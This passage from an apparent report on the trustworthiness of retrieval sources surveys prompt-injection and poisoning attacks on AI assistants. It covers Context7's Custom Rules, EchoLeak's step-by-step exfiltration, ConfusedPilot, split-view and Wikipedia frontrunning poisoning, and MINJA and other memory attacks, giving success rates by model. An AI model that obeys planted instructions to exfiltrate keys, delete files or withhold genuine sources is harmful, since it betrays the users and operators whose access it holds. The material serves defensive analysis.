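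If the assistant has tools, the file's author can try to get more than praise. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Zenity demonstrated attacks at the 2025 Black Hat security conference in which invisible prompts in documents made ChatGPT extract a user's data. Zenity also planted instructions in tickets in Jira, a system for tracking bugs and tasks, and obtained secret API keys when the code editor Cursor read the tickets. Both attacks used the access of the person who opened the text. Similarly, if a recruiter's assistant can search the company's files, any applicant could use a submitted document to try to reach them.

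### Private and shared indexes

An operator can store uploads privately by recording the owner of each passage and searching only the passages that the current user may see. In the notation used earlier, the system answers user u from

R(q, D₀ ∪ Dᵤ)

where D₀ is the operator's own collection and Dᵤ contains only that user's files. A file belonging to another customer can't appear in the results, however closely it matches the question. The search software has to apply this restriction before it ranks the passages. Telling the model to ignore other customers' files would still expose it to their text.

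In a shared index, the search covers everybody's uploads:

R(q, D₀ ∪ D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

Each uploader can now add documents that the assistant may use to answer other people's questions. A customer could upload a fake service bulletin stating that the descaling interval is now twelve months. Other customers would then get the false interval from the assistant without knowing that the document existed. PoisonedRAG and the single-document attacks described earlier assume this kind of access.

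Sharing a file also increases how often the model reads it, which can raise the overall risk even when any one question is much less likely to retrieve the file. If a model follows a planted instruction 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, a recruiter who asks one question about the file faces a 5% chance that the attack succeeds. In a shared index that handles 500 questions a month and retrieves the file for a tenth of them, the model reads it 50 times, and the chance of at least one success rises to 92% if the readings are independent.

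Permissions also vary between readers. An instruction that has no effect in a customer's session may work when a manager's question retrieves the same passage, because the manager's assistant can open more records. The uploader only has to wait for such a question, as with the stored lead in ForcedLeak.

Sharing uploads lets other owners of a discontinued machine use a customer's good repair guide, and it saves members of a team from each uploading the same contracts. A workspace limited to one team is a reasonable compromise when the members know one another, since they can ask who added a strange document. They may still add an outsider's file without realising it. For example, a recruiter who saves a CV in the hiring team's workspace exposes several more people to any hidden text in it.

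Files can also be shared unintentionally. An employee may copy a customer's attachment into a team folder that the assistant indexes, or an operator may store an answer given to one customer and reuse it when another asks the same question. If that answer came from a private upload, the upload's content reaches the second customer even though the search restriction worked.

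## Third-party APIs and partner feeds

The coffee company's assistant also reads text that other firms supply. When a customer asks about a spare part, the assistant calls a distributor's API, an interface that lets one program request data from another, and reads the reply. Every night the manufacturer sends a file with specifications, care instructions and recall notices for its machines, and the company loads it into its index.

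Both firms supply text under an agreement. The company knows whom to phone about a mistake and can drop a careless supplier, which it can't do with a stranger who fills in a public form. But the agreement identifies only the sender, who may not have written the text.

Developers tend to trust data from third-party APIs more than users' input and to check it less strictly, especially when a well-known company supplies it, according to *Unsafe Consumption of APIs*. This is an entry in the 2023 top ten for APIs from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, as Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Unsafe Consumption of APIs?* explains. The entry lists conventional software weaknesses, such as unencrypted connections and missing validation. But a planted instruction can pass validation because it is ordinary text in a field meant for text.

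### Live responses and bulk loads

An API response usually reaches the model seconds after the customer's question, so nobody reads it first. The operator can run automatic checks, but the customer has to wait for them. The manufacturer's nightly file arrives hours before anyone asks about it. Supply-chain guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), issued with agencies in seven other countries, advises organisations to hold outside data on an isolated system, scan it, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. This is practical for the nightly file but rarely for a live API response.

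The disadvantage of a feed is that bad text persists. Suppose an attacker controls both suppliers' servers for three hours one night. If the assistant calls the distributor's API 40 times an hour, it reads up to 120 tampered replies. The problem ends when the distributor regains control, unless the company has stored some of the replies for reuse. The manufacturer's file goes out only once in those three hours, but the company's index then holds the false text until something replaces it. A full feed resends every record, so it overwrites the false one the next night. An incremental feed sends only changed records, so the false one could remain for months if the manufacturer restores its own copy without sending a correction.

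The company can limit what it accepts from either source. If the descaling interval must be a whole number of months, the field can't contain an instruction. It could still contain a false value, such as 12, which the company could detect only by comparing it with another source, like the printed manual. A free-text field for care notes can contain an instruction or a false claim.

### What authentication, encryption and signatures prove

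When the assistant connects to the distributor over HTTPS, the distributor's server presents a certificate showing that it controls the domain name. Encryption then prevents outsiders from reading or changing the data on the way.

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the company recorded a file's hash when it approved the file, it can later check whether a newly received file has the same hash. A digital signature ties a hash to a sender. The manufacturer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content.

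None of these checks examines the claims or instructions in the text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that hashes and signatures verify only that data matches its source and miss changes made before publication. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and partners from the US, Australia, the UK and New Zealand, includes a similar caution about content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. These records alone don't show whether the content is true.

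| What goes wrong | Authenticated, encrypted connection | Hash or signature | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counterparty is hostile | Confirms that the counterparty sent the text | Confirms that the counterparty signed it | Whether the text is honest |
| An attacker controls its account or server | Usually valid, because the attacker uses real credentials or the real server | Fails if the attacker can't use the signing key, and otherwise passes | Who wrote the text |
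| It passes on text from its own users | Confirms that the counterparty sent the text | Confirms that nobody changed the text after signing | Who the users are and what they want |
| Content changes after approval | Valid, even if the domain has a new owner | A hash of the approved version reveals the change, but a new signature on new text passes | Whether the change is harmless |

Signatures are most useful against a break-in if the supplier keeps the signing key away from the server that stores the text, because an intruder who alters the stored care instructions then can't produce a valid signature. That protection disappears if the supplier's software automatically signs whatever is in the database each night. The NSA guidance also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. This would help the supplier trace a bad edit, though it wouldn't show that an edit is correct.

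The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) concludes that established practices such as access control, monitoring and encryption can handle many training-data risks, but that stopping poisoned data also requires filtering, which existing security measures cover poorly.

### Hostile and compromised counterparties

A supplier has a contract and a reputation to lose, so it is unlikely to plant an instruction that steals customer data. But it may have a commercial reason to slant the facts. A distributor that sells descaling fluid could shorten the recommended descaling interval from three months to one, and customers would buy three times as much. The text would look like cautious advice, and the distributor could defend it as such.

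A supplier could also make the assistant useless on a subject by causing it to give vague answers. Zhang and colleagues study this kind of attack, assuming the attacker has access to a data feed or similar source, and argue that users will probably blame the vague answers on gaps in the corpus. For example, a distributor could fill its notes on a rival's machine with invented disagreements between experts.

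The Australian guidance recommends writing security requirements into contracts and making sure that suppliers report incidents. These clauses give suppliers a reason to behave and require them to warn customers, but someone still has to notice the false text. The guidance also lists ownership among the things to assess, because control of a supplier can change. For example, a competitor might later buy a distributor that was independent when the company approved it.

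An attacker who breaks into a supplier gains the access that the contract gives the supplier. APIsec's *Unsafe API Consumption* describes how customers of SwissBorg, a cryptocurrency platform, lost money after attackers compromised Kiln, a partner whose API SwissBorg used. SwissBorg had no direct control over the exploit and reimbursed the losses from its own funds. The case is good evidence that a breach in one firm's system can harm another firm's customers, but no language model was involved, so it provides little evidence of how often planted text would work.

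### Context7 and text from a provider's users

The best-documented case of planted text involves Context7, a service from the company Upstash that gives AI coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Context7 delivers the documentation through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. Programs that supply tools or data through MCP are called MCP servers.

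Context7 let the maintainers of a library add "Custom Rules", instructions meant to help an assistant use the library's documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, Context7 passed these rules to assistants unchanged. Noma, the company that found ForcedLeak, showed that anyone with a GitHub account could register a new library, put malicious instructions in its rules and wait for a developer's assistant to request the documentation.

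In Noma's test, the assistant searched the developer's computer for .env files, which often contain passwords and API keys. It sent their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, then deleted local files under the pretext of tidying up. The attacker never contacted the developer's computer directly.

Context7 offered only two tools, one to find a library and one to fetch its documentation, and both were read-only (MCPProxy, *ContextCrush, DockerDash, and the Death of Trusted MCP Servers*, 2026). The coding assistant did the damage with its own permissions on the developer's machine. An operator who reviews only what an outside service can do will therefore underestimate the risk from one that only returns text.

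Noma notified Upstash on 18 February 2026, and Upstash started work the next day. On 23 February it deployed a fix that sanitises the rules and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), came almost six months later, on 18 August. It covers Context7 versions up to 2.1.2 and gives a severity score of 6.4 out of 10, or "medium", although the press had called the flaw critical. The score comes from the security company VulnCheck, whose advisory, *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, credits Noma's researcher Eli Ainhorn. VulnCheck rated the damage to Context7 as none and the damage to connected systems as high, and assumed that the attacker has an ordinary account.

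An attacker who adds a fake library to Context7 still has to attract requests for it, and developers have no reason to ask about a library they don't know. Context7's own popularity, with about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads, doesn't help much with this. Noma's researchers say an attacker can make a library look credible by manipulating its GitHub reputation, popularity rankings and trust scores. Their test shows what happens after a request, but not how many requests a fake library would get.

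Backslash Security, which also examined Context7, disagrees that the fault lies with the service. It calls the problem a structural consequence of connecting third-party data to an assistant, and notes that Context7 tells users they rely on it at their own risk. It also credits Upstash with introducing trust scores and planning to require sign-up for anyone adding a source.

That explanation fits the documentation better than it fits the Custom Rules. Documentation has to come from third parties, but Upstash chose to build a feature that let anyone who registered a library give the assistant instructions. Sanitising the rules was a reasonable fix, but an attacker can still recommend a malicious package in the documentation itself. Xu and colleagues list two research attacks, RACG and ImportSnare, that manipulate AI-written code through poisoned examples, documentation or software dependencies.

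There is little research on defences at this stage. In the same survey, 42 papers are mainly about attacking the corpus before retrieval, while only 4 are mainly about defending it there, through integrity checks, provenance records and the removal of bad text.

### Expired domains and timed edits

The classic study of content that changes after approval concerns training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker could get harmful material into a large public dataset, a question that most earlier research had not addressed.

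Publishers of large image datasets often release a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Researchers then download the images, sometimes years after the publisher collected them. Meanwhile, some of the domains expire, and anyone can buy them and serve different images from the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the researchers see different content at the same address.

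| Dataset | Year released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

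For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. (For $1,000, the paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, slightly higher than the figures in its table.) Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, after nearly a year of collection, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000.

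The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They returned an error message instead of images, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also obtained valid HTTPS certificates for the domains. A downloader that required an encrypted connection would have detected nothing wrong, because the certificate correctly identified the domain's current owner.

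Such small shares can matter in training. In a local test, the team replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. The team also looked for signs that somebody had already done this to two of the datasets. They found only one domain that fitted the pattern, and its new owner was showing advertisements.

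Their second attack, frontrunning, suits sites such as Wikipedia, where editors often remove vandalism within minutes. Dataset builders don't copy the live site. They use official snapshots, which for English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker could therefore estimate when the snapshot would reach article i from the previous one:

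tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the published start time of the current snapshot, and the bracketed term is how long the previous snapshot took to reach the article. Most of these predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of when the snapshot actually reached the article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

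Carlini and colleagues combined the timing errors with records of how quickly editors reverse changes, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits to test this, and they concede that blocked accounts and edit limits would probably keep a real attacker below these rates. The estimate is more useful for attacks on a few chosen articles, where the attacker could also try again after each reversal.

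"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposed publishing a hash of each image to stop split-view poisoning. The maintainers of six of the datasets it studied later did so. But a hash also changes when a website resizes or re-encodes an image for legitimate reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of them probably harmless.

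The paper suggested countering frontrunning by taking snapshots in random order or delaying each one so trusted editors could correct it. On English Wikipedia, extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The NSA guidance repeated the paper's costs and percentages as current risks in 2025, but they were measured in 2022 and 2023, before some users began checking the new hashes.

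### From training data to a retrieval corpus

An operator who builds an index from a Wikipedia snapshot, as in several of the poisoning experiments, faces the frontrunning problem too. The percentages matter less than in training, since one false passage can be enough, as in the single-document attacks. Recovery is also easier, because the operator can delete the passage.

Expired domains are a risk wherever an operator has approved an address instead of a particular text. If the manufacturer's feed links to manuals on a former distributor's website and the company's software fetches them, anyone who buys that domain after it expires can write the manuals. ForcedLeak also relied on an expired domain that was still on an approved list. An operator can regularly check when the domains on its list last changed hands, a check Carlini and colleagues used to look for past attacks.

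Scheduled imports have the same weakness as snapshots. Suppose the manufacturer corrects a false edit after d hours and the company imports the full file every T hours, with T longer than d. An edit made at a random time has a d/T chance of being imported, and if it is, it stays in the company's index for T hours. Its expected time in the index is therefore (d/T) × T = d hours. An attacker who knows the schedule can make the edit just before an import and get the full T hours. If the manufacturer corrects the edit after two hours, a randomly timed edit spends an expected 2 hours in the index, while a well-timed one spends 24 hours there with a nightly import and about 720 with a monthly import.

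Importing more often reduces that advantage. Holding each file until the manufacturer has had time to correct it could remove the advantage, if the company applies the corrections before indexing. But holding files also delays legitimate updates, including recall notices, so an employee might read those notices as soon as they arrive and release them early.

Hashes work better here for flagging changed documents than for rejecting them. When a manual's hash changes, software can compare the two versions and show a reviewer the altered lines, which is much easier with text than with millions of images. A changed descaling interval would stand out in a short list of edits, but the reviewer would still need to ask the manufacturer whether it was right. Comparing versions is less useful for live API responses, because they are supposed to change.

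None of the cases above involves an AI assistant reading a feed between business partners, so the risk has to be inferred from those cases. An attacker would need better access than Context7 required, such as a login at the manufacturer or one of its suppliers. But an attacker with that access would find few other documents competing with theirs for retrieval, because the company may hold only one set of care instructions for each machine.

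Suppose three firms handle the feed, and each has an independent 2% chance a year of being used to plant false text. The chance that at least one is used this way is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. With the other invented probabilities from the wiki example, the feed's product is 0.059 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.012, about three times the wiki's. An import check that caught four in five altered records would reduce it to about 0.0024.

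## Internal documentation

An operator usually gives its own documents the highest trust level. They can hardly be wrong about matters the operator itself decides. The coffee company sets its staff's leave, for example, so its leave policy outranks any web page on the subject. On other matters, such as how often a machine needs descaling, its documents deserve trust only because the company controls who writes them.

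Staff must log in to edit internal documentation, so each edit is recorded under a name, and permissions limit which pages each person can change. Editors can reverse a bad change because the edit history keeps the old text. The company can also dismiss or sue an employee who sabotages a manual, while it has little leverage over a stranger who posts reviews. But the history and the sanctions help only after somebody notices the false text, and the recorded name is wrong if someone else used the account.

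### What counts as internal

These controls vary a great deal between the places where a company keeps text. The table shows typical arrangements.

| Store | Who can write | Check before the assistant can use a change | What the history records | Text from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed policy library | A few named owners | A second person approves it | Author, approver and exact change | Rare, and the approver sees it |
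| Open wiki | Every employee | None | Author and exact change | Whatever staff paste in |
| Chat export | Everyone in the channel, including guests and automated accounts | None | The sender, if the export keeps the name | Forwarded messages and customers' words |
| Shared drive with guest accounts | Staff, suppliers, agencies and clients | None | Who uploaded a file, seldom who wrote it | Often much of the content |

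A chat export also includes remarks that nobody meant as reference material. If a technician writes that the interval might be twelve months now and a colleague corrects her an hour later, the index may store the two messages in different chunks, and the system may retrieve only the first. On a shared drive, a design agency's guest account may still work long after the agency finished its leaflet. An operator that labels all four stores "internal" trusts the agency's uploads as much as the leave policy.

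### Insiders, stolen accounts and excess permissions

A malicious employee already has an account, knows what colleagues ask, and can often edit the correct document instead of adding a false one that must compete with it for retrieval. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) studies this attacker in US government systems that answer questions about tax and benefits. The insider changes one number in a document and leaves the rest unchanged.

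An insider who changes one figure in a document barely affects how it is retrieved. Raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the passage's embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. The altered passage still ranks for the same questions, and a filter that looks for unusual embeddings has almost no difference to detect. In a test with 430 altered values based on real tax documents, embedding-based defences missed 79% to 90% of them. Signatures don't help if the insider can sign the altered file.

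Patil's tool extracts each figure and compares it with the same figure elsewhere in the corpus, and it caught all 430 attacks. But Patil also generated those attacks and wrote about 120 patterns for the tool to recognise US tax and benefit terms, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would work on other subjects. The tool also needs a second source for each figure, which a company with a single manual doesn't have.

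People with inside access sometimes corrupt working records. In 2020, a former executive of Stradis Healthcare used secret accounts to sabotage shipping data, which delayed deliveries of protective equipment to hospitals, according to *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025). The case didn't involve a language model, but it shows that staff can't identify a saboteur from an edit history if they don't know about the saboteur's account.

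A thief who steals an employee's password gets the same access, but the edit history shows the employee's name and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter the thief. The same paper cites a 2023 breach at Reddit, in which an intruder used a phishing site to trick an employee and reached internal data. The risk to a document source grows with the number of accounts that can edit it. If each account had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure), a wiki that 500 people can edit would have a 39% chance of at least one stolen editing account, while a library with two editors would have a 0.2% chance. Most thieves want data or money and won't edit the wiki, though the stolen account would let them.

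Software can have excessive rights as well. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) examined a production database of about 42 million entries that describes a company's code and that AI agents query through MCP. The connections shared one database session that didn't distinguish between users, so any logged-in session could read and change entries. Programs on a developer's machine may also inherit saved credentials. An outsider who got a program to run there could then write to the database without stealing a password.

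### ConfusedPilot

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), an early study of attacks by a hostile colleague, tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's files. The attacker is a low-ranking employee who can save a document in SharePoint and share it with the victim and Copilot, but can't edit the genuine documents. The study excludes break-ins to the software.

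In the main example, a manager wrote a sales report that showed growth, and the attacker added a fake one that showed a slump. The false figures alone didn't work, because Copilot described and linked to both reports, which would probably have made a reader suspicious. When the attacker added a sentence claiming that the fake report overrode all others, Copilot left out the genuine one. Another sentence stopped Copilot from citing any source, and a false confidentiality notice made it refuse questions on the whole subject.

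After the fake report was deleted, Copilot kept using a stored copy in its answers for a time, so an employee who checked the citation would have found a dead link. The planted documents also took time to affect Copilot's answers, and took longer when the drive held more documents on the subject.

These results are for the 2024 version of Copilot, which Microsoft has since changed. It is also less reassuring today that the false figures failed on their own, because the one-document attacks of 2026 often worked even when the context included correct passages. Zhurekbay and colleagues list insiders and edits to internal knowledge bases among the routes for their attack, but they tested it on public question sets, not on a workplace assistant.

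### How a supplier's PDF becomes company guidance

Outside text can reach an internal store without a hostile employee or a stolen password. Suppose the distributor that sells descaling fluid emails the coffee company a PDF recommending monthly descaling, although the manufacturer recommends every three months. A buyer saves the PDF to a shared folder. A colleague later asks the staff assistant to summarise the folder's material on machine care and saves the result on the wiki as "Descaling guidance". The company's software then indexes the page for the support assistant.

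| Stage | Recorded author | Recorded source | What still identifies the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email attachment | The distributor | Outside email | The sender's address and the letterhead |
| PDF in the shared folder | The buyer | Shared drive | The letterhead inside the file |
| Summary on the wiki | The colleague | Company wiki | Nothing, unless the summary mentions it |
| Passage in the index | The company | Internal documentation | Nothing |

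A customer who asks about descaling may now be told "every month" on the company's own authority. The distributor had no write access to the wiki, but its claim ended up there without anyone breaking a rule. The result is a loss of origin, because the claim no longer looks like a salesman's advice.

Summarising can disable some attacks. According to *MemPoison* (2026), attacks that depend on a particular sequence of words weaken when a model rewrites the text before storing it. A false claim is more likely to survive, because a good summary preserves a document's claims. The summary stays even if the company later deletes the PDF. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe the same problem when an honest employee saves a Copilot answer as a new document, and that answer was based on a fake report. The attacker can then delete the fake report, and later answers will draw on the employee's file.

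Indexing software can separate text from the record of its origin even when nobody saves a summary. LightRAG, a retrieval system, extracts the people, things and rules that documents mention and stores short descriptions of them alongside the original passages. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter that excluded passages from unregistered documents. For one unregistered amendment to the regulations, the filter removed every original passage, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through the stored descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases.

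Such a step also makes a bad answer harder to trace. Xu and colleagues list a method, RAGForensics, that finds the passage responsible for a malicious output. In the descaling example, it would identify the wiki summary, but someone would then have to remember which files had been in the folder.

### EchoLeak

An employee's mailbox is an internal store, and a password limits who can read it. But anyone with the address can add text to it, with little besides the spam filter to stop them.

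Microsoft 365 Copilot searches employees' emails as well as their files. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract a firm's data from Copilot with a single email. It named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the steps:

1. The attacker sends an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence, which gets it past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions.
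2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts confidential data into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's software loads that address automatically, as it would to display a picture, and the request carries the data to the attacker.

Microsoft's software blocked requests to unapproved addresses, but the researchers sent theirs through a Microsoft service on the approved list. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

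*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it on 11 June. It said it knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, where "real-world" means that researchers attacked a commercial product, not that anyone fell victim to it.

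Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024 in which an outside email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link, though the user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim Security found EchoLeak.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring only its own computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

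Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal documents in the prompt. Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. But a salesperson who asks Copilot what a client wanted needs it to use those messages.

### Assistants that remember

Many assistants store notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or the state of a project. An operator could reasonably class this memory as internal, because its own system writes it. But the assistant writes some of the notes after reading outside text. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

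M′ = M ∪ W(q, d, M)

y = G(q′, R(q′, M′))

In the first conversation, the user asks a question about a document, and the memory writer adds notes to the system's memory. In a later conversation, the user asks another question, the system retrieves relevant notes, and the model writes the answer. The document appears only in the first conversation, so unless the system recorded where a note came from, nothing in the later one connects the note to the document's author.

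In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a demonstration published by the security company Forcepoint in 2026, Faizan describes a hypothetical travel assistant that reads a web page with hidden text naming a fake emergency booking service. The assistant stores the name and, a month later, recommends the service to a user whose flight has been cancelled. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reported this as a huge security risk. However, Forcepoint's code is a short script with no language model. Its fixed rules look for phrases that its own sample page contains, and Faizan calls it a concept and not a full attack. The demonstration explains the mechanism but can't show that a real assistant would store the text.

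There is better evidence that people are attempting injection. Microsoft (2026) reports many attempts on the public web to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories. Some sites offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request, which includes an instruction to remember a company as the best in its field. Ordinary marketing departments have a motive to do this, so the attempts need not come from hackers.

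Pulipaka and colleagues added an attack text to 700 combinations of documents and goals and tested whether real models would store a false memory about the user. Some of these memories were preferences or beliefs, and others were working instructions, such as where to send exported files. In separate conversations, they then measured how often a model acted on a false memory that the system had retrieved for a related request.

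| Model | False preference: stored | False preference: used once retrieved | False working instruction: stored | False working instruction: used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
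| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

When assistants wrote their own memories, most models stored nearly everything, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored few of the false working instructions. Storage rates were lower for every model when a separate program wrote the memories. The system retrieved a poisoned memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. The full attack, from document to final behaviour, succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related tasks where the assistant could act.

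An automated search had refined the attack text over many rounds. A simpler attack, a fake user review containing the false memory, almost never worked on the GPT models but got 79% of false preferences into DeepSeek's memory. The researchers also tried attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of 25 worked on each. They picked these from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that live products are vulnerable but is not an estimate of how often an attack works.

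Telling the model not to store memories from outside documents helped unevenly. With optimised instructions, the rate at which Kimi stored false preferences fell from 95.0% to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to those instructions.

### MINJA and its critics

Some assistants share one memory among all users, so a colleague can poison it by asking questions. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called MINJA. One target was an assistant for hospital records that saves each question with the reasoning it used and retrieves similar cases as examples.

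The attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now under patient B. The assistant reasons from that claim and saves the case. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the added claim each time, and the assistant repeats the faulty reasoning because it retrieves the earlier cases as examples. Eventually the memory contains an ordinary question about A, followed by reasoning that tells the assistant to look up B. A doctor who later asks about A may get B's prescriptions.

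The assistants produced and saved the faulty reasoning for over 95% of attack questions, averaged within each test setting. People often quote an attack success rate of over 70%. The paper's current version gives an average of 76.8%, ranging from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for one shopping assistant.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The memories started empty or with four records, and other users' questions never mentioned the targeted patient or product, so no correct example competed with the poisoned ones. As the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on the patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% in the two other settings tested, so adding ordinary questions doesn't always weaken the attack.

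Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argued that these conditions were idealised. They put six correct records into the hospital assistant's memory beforehand, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.7% on GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. When the assistant retrieved ten records instead of three, the rates were 38% and 27% respectively.

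This objection is fair, but the test used only one pair of patients and two attack questions, while the original used fifteen questions for each target. The test also matched records by counting differing characters, whereas Dong and colleagues compared embeddings. Counting characters favours records that mention only the targeted patient's number. MINJA's published rates are probably too high for a subject that staff ask about every day. For a new patient or product, though, the memory may contain no correct examples.

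Other criticism concerns how memory systems store text. *MemPoison* found that MINJA works less well when a system selects and summarises what it keeps. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that another attack, Zombie Agents, has to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

Letting a model grade its own memories isn't a dependable safeguard. Sunil and colleagues gave each new record a trust score, based largely on a model's assessment. With GPT-4o-mini the system rejected all 23 candidates, leaving the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash it accepted 82, of which 54 were poisoned, and gave every one of them a perfect score.

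### The case for and against the top rank

The argument for ranking internal documents first is that few people can write to them, even fewer are hostile, and the company can usually trace and reverse a bad edit.

The counterargument is that a bad document is more likely to affect answers once it is in the internal documentation. Often nobody reviews it, there may be only one other page on the subject, and models tend to favor official-looking sources. For these reasons, the wiki in the earlier invented example was slightly riskier than the public ticket form. Faizan's proposed scoring system for memories also assumes that internal sources are safer, rating company wikis and internal knowledge bases as low risk. It would rate the distributor's descaling advice as low risk as soon as the advice reached the wiki. A separate check for contradictions might still catch the advice if the three-month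 interval was already in the assistant's memory.

Both arguments depend on who counts as a writer. The wiki example assumed a 2% chance of a hostile employee in a year. If staff also save 400 outside files a year and one in 2,000 contains something hostile, the company should expect 0.2 hostile files a year, ten times the expected number of hostile employees. The outsiders behind those files don't fear dismissal. The claim that a store has few hostile writers is therefore doubtful if it includes outside text, even when the staff are loyal.

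A reviewed policy library can deserve the most trust, provided the reviewer checks the facts and their sources. A list of approved files can't replace the reviewer. In the construction study, filtering by such a list was the most effective defence, but it couldn't tell a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment. An open wiki deserves less trust than a reviewed library. Guest uploads and outside emails deserve about as much trust as a customer's ticket, and an assistant's memory deserves no more than the least trusted text the assistant has read.

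## How language models respond to the stated source of a text

An operator who knows where a passage came from can tell the model, for example by putting "customer review" or "manufacturer's manual" above it. The model might then refuse to take instructions from the passage, or believe it less readily. Developers have worked mostly on the first effect. A label can also mislead the model, because many models readily adopt a false answer that comes with official-sounding words.

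### The instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy ranks a system message above a user's message, and a user's message above a tool's output. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Wallace and colleagues formalised the idea in 2024 and assembled training data to teach it. In these terms, indirect prompt injection succeeds when a tool's output overrides the user. Many of the chatbot plugins undermined the hierarchy by mislabelling text.

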